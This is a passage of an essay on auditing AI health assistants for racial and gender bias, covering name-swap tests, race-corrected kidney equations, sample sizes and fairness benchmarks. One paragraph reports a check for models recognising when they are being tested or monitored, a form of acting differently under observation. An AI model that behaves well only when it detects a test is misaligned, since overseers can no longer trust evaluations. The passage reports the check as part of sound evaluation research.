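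In their own experiment, they sent requests in Spanish to three models, opening each with a Chilean name that signalled gender and, in most cases, high or low social status. Most effects were small and not significant. The clearest were in advice about employment, where GPT-4o mini was more positive towards users with high-status names and Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards those with low-status names. The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. Each test was a single message, so the experiment doesn't yet examine the long, personal exchanges that the argument is about.

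### What laboratory cases and real conversations miss

With a prepared case, the auditor can keep every word except the cue the same, a clinician can supply the right answer, and other researchers can repeat the test. But the auditor also decides what the patient mentions. A real user with chest pain may not mention it until the third paragraph, may describe it in dialect, or may leave it out until the assistant asks. If an assistant is worse at drawing out such details from some groups, testing it with a tidy summary of symptoms won't reveal the problem.

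Replaying real messages reflects the variety of actual requests and how common each kind is. It may also reduce the chance that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. OpenAI searched GPT-5.6's written reasoning for signs that the model was considering how it would be graded or monitored. It found very few in simulations based on real use and considerably more in some of its constructed tests. Those tests concerned honesty and other behaviour, so it is unknown whether the same holds for bias.

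Swapping the name on a real message leaves most signs of the user's identity unchanged. Eloundou and colleagues point out that people in different groups write differently and ask about different things, and their method can't detect bias that arises from these differences. If the original message was in African American Vernacular English, both the "Black" and the "White" replies are responses to that dialect. The swapped name may also have little effect, since models often fail to infer a user's race from it.

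The alternative is to compare the replies that real Black and White users received. That would include dialect, topic and everything else, but the auditor would have to know who belongs to which group. Companies mostly don't know, and Abeliuk and colleagues note that the large public collections of conversations lack this information too. Guessing from names or addresses blurs the result. Suppose two groups are the same size and the auditor misclassifies a share e of each. Then

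$$\text{observed gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

If 20 percent of users were in the wrong group, a true gap of ten points would look like six. Even with perfect labels, a gap might arise because the groups asked different questions.

Asking users to state their race would solve the labelling problem, but health conversations are among the most private data a company holds, and adding race, age and location makes a person easier to identify even without a name. Users would also have to consent, and those who did might differ from those who didn't. Eloundou and colleagues protected privacy by letting only GPT-4o process the private chats, while people checked its work on public ones. Because no person read the private replies, any bias in them that GPT-4o failed to detect stayed hidden.

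Outside researchers have less data to work with. Eloundou and colleagues published instructions for imitating ChatGPT with an invented user profile, but nobody outside the company can rerun their study on the original messages. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies that deploy models to users should disclose information about those users and how answers are personalised, and should test fairness at several levels. These companies are best placed to do this because they hold the conversations. They also have the most to lose from a bad result, which is a reason to let outside auditors see at least the totals for each group.

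## How to build an audit of AI advice from the clinical cases

Whoever audits an AI assistant, whether its own company or an outsider, has to choose the tests. Doctors who revise clinical formulas and computer scientists who study fair algorithms have both worked on that problem, but they rarely cite each other. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, checked 39,203 citations in three years of papers from a leading conference on algorithmic fairness and found that only 1.3 percent were to leading medical journals. They also looked at seven documents in which medical societies reconsidered race-based algorithms, and none cited that conference or any major machine-learning conference.

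### Which test finds which fault

The three kinds of fault in the clinical tools need different tests. Swapping the patient's race exposes the kidney multiplier, but it can't expose the oximeter's error or the cost software's badly chosen target, because neither tool takes race as an input.

| Fault | Clinical example | Test that finds it | Possible form in an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written correction | Kidney race multiplier | Swap, or reading the formula | Repeats a withdrawn equation |
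| Missing correction | Pulse oximeter | Accuracy by group, against a reference measurement | Trusts a reading that is less accurate for one group |
| Wrong target | Cost software | Outcome data | Reassures people because raters liked reassuring answers |

### Where group information gets in

Suppose a hospital group wants to add an assistant to its patient website. Patients will open a kidney result and ask what it means, whether they need a specialist and which medicines are safe. The auditor starts by listing every place where a patient's group could affect the answer. The obvious ones are the question, the medical record and the assistant's stored memory.

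The developer's own instructions are easier to overlook. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) includes a test prompt that tells the model to use a separate MDRD equation if the patient is Black, and sample code with the old multiplier of 1.212. For the example patient, a 73-year-old White man with a creatinine of 1.4, the code calculates an eGFR of 49.7. For a Black man of the same age with the same creatinine, it would calculate 60.2. An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so if these results persisted, only the White man would get that diagnosis. The 2021 equation gives both men an eGFR of 53.

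The answer key can contain the fault too. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) lists a benchmark whose MDRD formula still has the 1.212 race coefficient. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports more than 20 errors in another set of calculators. One calculator used 0.7 instead of 0.9 for men in the race-free 2021 equation, which makes the result about 26 percent too low for any man with a creatinine above 0.9. An auditor using that key would mark an assistant's correct answers wrong for most men and conclude that it served women better.

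### Deciding in advance which differences are right

Before seeing any answers, the auditor should list which differences in advice are warranted. An auditor who waits can probably find a reason for any gap that turns up. Each entry needs its evidence and a review date, since in 2010 most kidney specialists would have put the race multiplier on the list. For the kidney assistant, the list might begin like this.

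| Difference in advice | Warranted? | Evidence | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher eGFR for a Black patient with the same creatinine | No | The 2021 task force withdrew the race term | When the societies recommend a new equation |
| Different eGFR for a man and a woman with the same creatinine | Yes, for now | The 2021 equation includes sex, though a newer equation does well without it | Every year |
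| Telling a Black transplant candidate about lost waiting time | Yes | The transplant network's rule covers only candidates registered as Black | When the rule changes |
| Warning about pregnancy when discussing ACE inhibitors | Yes | These drugs, common in kidney disease, can harm a fetus | When the drug labels change |

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, left 22 cases out of its gender swaps, such as those about pregnancy or prostate complaints. This stops warranted differences from counting as bias, but it also means that nobody checks whether the model makes them. A better audit would keep such cases as a separate test in which the advice should change.

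Aljohani and colleagues call any change in the model's decision "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes that have no clinical justification. For example, a recent hospital stay might reasonably make a case more urgent, but a family's income should not unless it affects how ill the child is or what history the staff can get.

### Running the swaps

The auditor then asks the assistant each kidney question in several versions: with no group information, with a stated race, with a name, in dialect, and with a stored conversation that hints at the user's background. The auditor should also repeat one version exactly to measure the instability floor, which is how much the answers vary when the question stays the same.

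*EQUITRIAGE* adds a useful control. One of its swaps changes a 59-year-old called Keisha from female to male and keeps the name. Another changes only the name, from Keisha to Aaliyah, which is also common among Black women. The second swap keeps the patient's group the same, so any change in decisions must come from noise or from a reaction to one particular name. An auditor who compared only Keisha with Emily could mistake either for racial bias.

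### How many cases it takes

Swaps show whether the advice changes. The auditor must also check whether it is right, separately for each group. Suppose the assistant gives wrong advice to 4 percent of one group and 8 percent of another. The number of cases per group needed to detect that gap is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.112}{0.0016} \approx 550$$

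Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With 100 cases per group, that chance would be only about 22 percent. Smaller gaps require many more cases. Distinguishing 4 percent from 6 percent takes about 1,860 cases per group, and distinguishing 4 percent from 5 percent takes about 6,700.

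The 550 must be different cases. Asking 55 questions ten times each also produces 550 answers, but answers to the same question tend to agree. If k is the number of answers per question and ρ the correlation between them, the answers are worth only

$$\frac{550}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{550}{1 + 9 \times 0.8} \approx 67$$

independent ones when ρ is 0.8. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, makes the same objection to ordinary sample-size calculations. It points to advice from the US standards agency NIST to use a statistical model that allows for the dependence, and to estimate power by simulation.

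Swapping only the patient's race requires fewer cases because each patient is compared with an otherwise identical one. If changing the race from White to Black made correct advice wrong in 5 percent of cases and wrong advice correct in 1 percent, about 290 pairs would be enough to detect the net change of 4 percentage points.

An audit based on the flip rate can appear to need even fewer cases, but small effects barely change that rate. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which tests AI models that check other models' safety, gives 185 as the number of cases needed to detect a flip rate 5 points above a floor of 5 percent. Because the flip rate rises with the square of the label's effect, 5 extra points means that the label either reverses the decision completely in one case out of 20 or shifts its probability by about 22 points in every case. An auditor looking for smaller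 effects should count the changes in each direction, as Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend.

Checking the assistant's number against the 2021 equation is easy but doesn't detect errors in the equation itself, so some of the test cases must come from people whose filtration rate researchers have measured directly.

### Cases close to a cut-off

Kidney advice changes at an eGFR of 20, the cut-off for transplant; at 30, below which doctors should not prescribe metformin; and at 60, the threshold for chronic kidney disease. An assistant that applied the old 1.159 multiplier would move a Black patient's result across one of these thresholds only if the unadjusted eGFR was between 17.3 and 20, 25.9 and 30, or 51.8 and 60.

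If the test cases ranged evenly from 15 to 120, only about one in seven would fall in those three ranges, so the assistant could race-correct every Black patient and still give the right advice about six times out of seven. The auditor should write extra cases for the three ranges and report them separately, because counting them with the rest would exaggerate how often an ordinary user would get bad advice. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) stresses that audit questions have to represent the people a model serves, or the audit can overstate or understate the gap.

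The set should also include cases in which the laboratory has changed its formula. *Reconsidering Race in Clinical Algorithms*, the Council of Medical Specialty Societies' report on a 2023 meeting, describes a patient whose eGFR has been steady for years and suddenly looks much worse for this reason. A 73-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.4, for example, would have his eGFR fall from 60 to 53 when the laboratory replaced MDRD with the 2021 equation. An assistant that sees both numbers should ask whether the formula changed before it tells him that his kidneys are failing. It should not assume that the formula explains the whole drop, since part of it may be real.

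### After the audit

If the audit finds a fault, the hospital has to know who received the advice. According to the National Academies, the New York coalition on race-based algorithms gave its members the similar task of planning how to speed up care for patients whose care had been delayed or harmed by race adjustment. Transplant hospitals had to search for old blood tests to do this. A hospital could avoid such a search by recording the model version, the equation and the laboratory result with each piece of advice, preferably in the patient's medical record rather than on the vendor's computers.

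The hospital can also use those records to test for a wrong target. For each group, it can check whether the people the assistant told to see a doctor did so, and how well their kidneys worked a year later. A gap between groups would not prove that the assistant was at fault, because patients also differ in whether they can get an appointment. But this test would detect a reassuring assistant that left one group with more undetected kidney disease, which the earlier tests might all miss.

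The hospital should repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the model, its instructions or its calculators. Even an unchanged model can get a different verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the margin of error around the fairness gap included the pass mark, and in none of the 43 where it didn't. A "pass" therefore means little unless the margin is reported with it. The hospital should also remeasure the instability floor, because versions of the same model can differ widely in how consistently they answer. In tests by Aljohani and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of a small medical model, MedGemma 4B, gave the same answer five times in a row in 98 percent of cases, while the pretrained version did so in under 4 percent.

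### When identical answers are wrong

A model trained to treat everyone alike may fail when groups should be treated differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them treated any difference between groups as a fault. They wrote 16,000 questions of their own, and the right answer distinguishes between groups in only half of them.

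Some of the questions are about American law. One asks whether a clothing shop that bans headwear could make a job applicant remove a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice. In another, a synagogue may limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. A model that always answers "neither" or "both" would get these questions wrong.

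Wang and colleagues score a model in two ways:

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{\text{correct distinctions}}{\text{questions that call for one}}$$

$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{\text{correct distinctions}}{\text{correct distinctions} + \text{unwarranted distinctions}}$$

An auditor can apply both measures to the kidney assistant. Suppose 100 questions call for different advice and 100 don't, and the assistant distinguishes correctly in 60 of the first set and needlessly in 20 of the second. Its difference awareness is 60 percent, and its contextual awareness is 75 percent, because 60 of the 80 distinctions it made were correct.

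GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructing models to be unbiased usually reduced their difference awareness. With this instruction, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that they were not.

Those models date from 2024. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspect that models can recognise the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had each model decide whether group membership should matter before answering, and this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. The fix is incomplete, since giving a model the correct first answer did not always improve the second.

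Neither study covers medicine, and Zhang and colleagues used only questions about values, such as whether to try to recruit more Black university teachers. People can reasonably reject the official answer to that question. A health audit is easier to defend when it uses differences that rest on clinical evidence.

Neutrophils are white blood cells that fight infection, and a low count can be a sign of serious illness. But many people with sub-Saharan African or Arabian heritage have a gene variant, called Duffy-null, that is associated with a harmless low count. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies reports that laboratories' failure to allow for this led to worry, specialist visits and costly tests, mostly for Black patients. Because everyone had the same normal range, an audit that only swapped the patient's race would have found nothing wrong.

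### The case for never varying advice

An opposing view is that advice should never depend on a patient's group. Its supporters can point to the muscle-mass claim, which also seemed to justify a difference. A strict rule is easy to test and leaves no room for unfounded exceptions. *Removing harmful race-based clinical algorithms*, a Digital Medicine Society toolkit for hospitals, takes a milder position. It advises staff to expect the objection that removing race makes care less individual, and to reply that individual care should rest on the most relevant evidence-based factors instead of broad racial categories.

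Most people seem comfortable with some use of race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries and found that 12.8 percent agreed that clinical decisions should never use race or ethnicity. About 75 percent were comfortable with race as an input to a clinical calculator, compared with 47 percent for postcode, which reformers often suggest as a replacement. Hospitals can learn something about trust from these results, but public comfort with a formula doesn't show that the formula is good.

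The rule is also hard to follow. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models to disregard race and gender moved their answers further from the ones they gave when they lacked that information. Having the model rewrite the case without race or gender, and then judge only the rewritten text, didn't work either. The information has to be removed before the model reads the case, but in a chat the patient may already have mentioned it.

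The neutrophil count is a fair test of both views. Suppose two healthy people, one from a Nigerian family and one from a Polish family, ask the assistant about a slightly low count, and that 80 of every 100 people like the first have the harmless Duffy variant, compared with 1 of every 100 like the second. If the assistant sends everyone to a specialist first, 80 of the first hundred have needless investigations. If it tells everyone to take the Duffy test first, 99 of the second hundred wait for a result that doesn't help them. Advice that varies with ancestry avoids most of both problems. It also matches a recommendation from Choosing Wisely, a US campaign against unnecessary care, to give otherwise healthy patients of African or Middle Eastern ancestry the Duffy test before more extensive investigations.

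Once the test result is known, ancestry adds no useful information, so a Polish patient and a Nigerian patient who both have the variant should get the same advice. The strict view is therefore right about the final decision but wrong about whom to test first. The assistant could also tell both people, in identical words, that anyone with family from those regions should ask for the test, an answer that uses ancestry but still passes a swap test.

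An algorithm that leaves race out can still rest on assumptions about it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that the race-neutral lung equation places a healthy Black person's expected result 62 percent of the way from the old figure for Black people to the old figure for White people. Using the equation therefore amounts to assuming that 62 percent of the gap is damage from social and environmental causes and the rest is normal. They cite an estimate from survey data that puts the share at 26 percent, but it can include only the causes the survey measured.

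### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Unlike a kidney equation, an assistant has no fixed formula, so an audit covers only the wordings auditors tried. The 2009 equation also stayed the same for 12 years, long enough for researchers to study it. A hospital may be able to require a fixed model version in its contract, but a person using a free chatbot at home cannot.

The transplant network had a list of every Black candidate, but nobody has one of the people who asked a chatbot about their kidneys. This makes it hard to choose representative questions and almost impossible to compensate anyone. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* studies a partial solution, in which several auditors test the same model and exchange only aggregated statistics. Hospitals could reach 550 cases per group this way without sharing patient records, but only for patients already in their records.

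Often there is no agreed right answer, either. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) examined advice to simulated mental health patients without a clinician's verdict on it. The researchers used three models to write 29,000 answers and four to judge them, and they warn that statistically significant findings of bias from such a setup may not generalise. An auditor who relies on a single AI judge can't tell how much of a result comes from the judge.

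Researchers can't measure how well a sick person's lungs would work if they were healthy, so they have judged lung equations by how well the results predict death or illness. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this method with an absurd equation that gives everyone the same expected lung function, whatever their age, sex or height. It predicted death within ten years better than either real equation. It scored 0.787, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.604 for the equation with race and 0.640 for the one without. This is probably because old people have weaker lungs and die sooner, and the absurd equation leaves the effect of age in its results. Auditors of AI advice could make the same mistake if they use whatever outcome is available as the reference.

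### Current proposals for health systems

Hospitals in the United States and Britain have received several sets of recommendations this year. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) recommends that executives who buy AI tools set up oversight before deployment, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. It includes a checklist to use before buying, sample contract clauses and criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a variable, with a lighter version for small hospitals. It also considers how well the plan would work as federal requirements shrink. Contract clauses matter more then, because a vendor whose contract requires it to give a hospital the test results must do so whatever the regulator requires.

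In England, the NHS Race and Health Observatory published *Towards trustworthy, equitable AI in the NHS* in September 2026, after meeting with health bodies in July. *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026) reports that the Observatory called for racial equity to be embedded in all NHS AI.

Some of these proposals allow algorithms to use race. *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity*, a review of published guidance, recommends algorithms that take account of race and ethnicity in countries where patterns of health differ between groups. Two medical societies have kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and fracture risk because removing it reduced accuracy too much for the groups the change was supposed to help. By contrast, a New York hospital found that a model for postpartum depression performed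 just as well without race, and chose that version.

The Council of Medical Specialty Societies considers race beneficial in an algorithm if the developers included it deliberately to reduce inequities and if it represents true biological differences supported by clinical evidence. The second condition is probably too strict. The race term in the colorectal cancer model helped because Black patients' family histories were incomplete, which is not a biological difference. A more workable rule would keep race only as long as removing it would make decisions worse for some group and no better measurement is available. It would also set a date to recheck both conditions.
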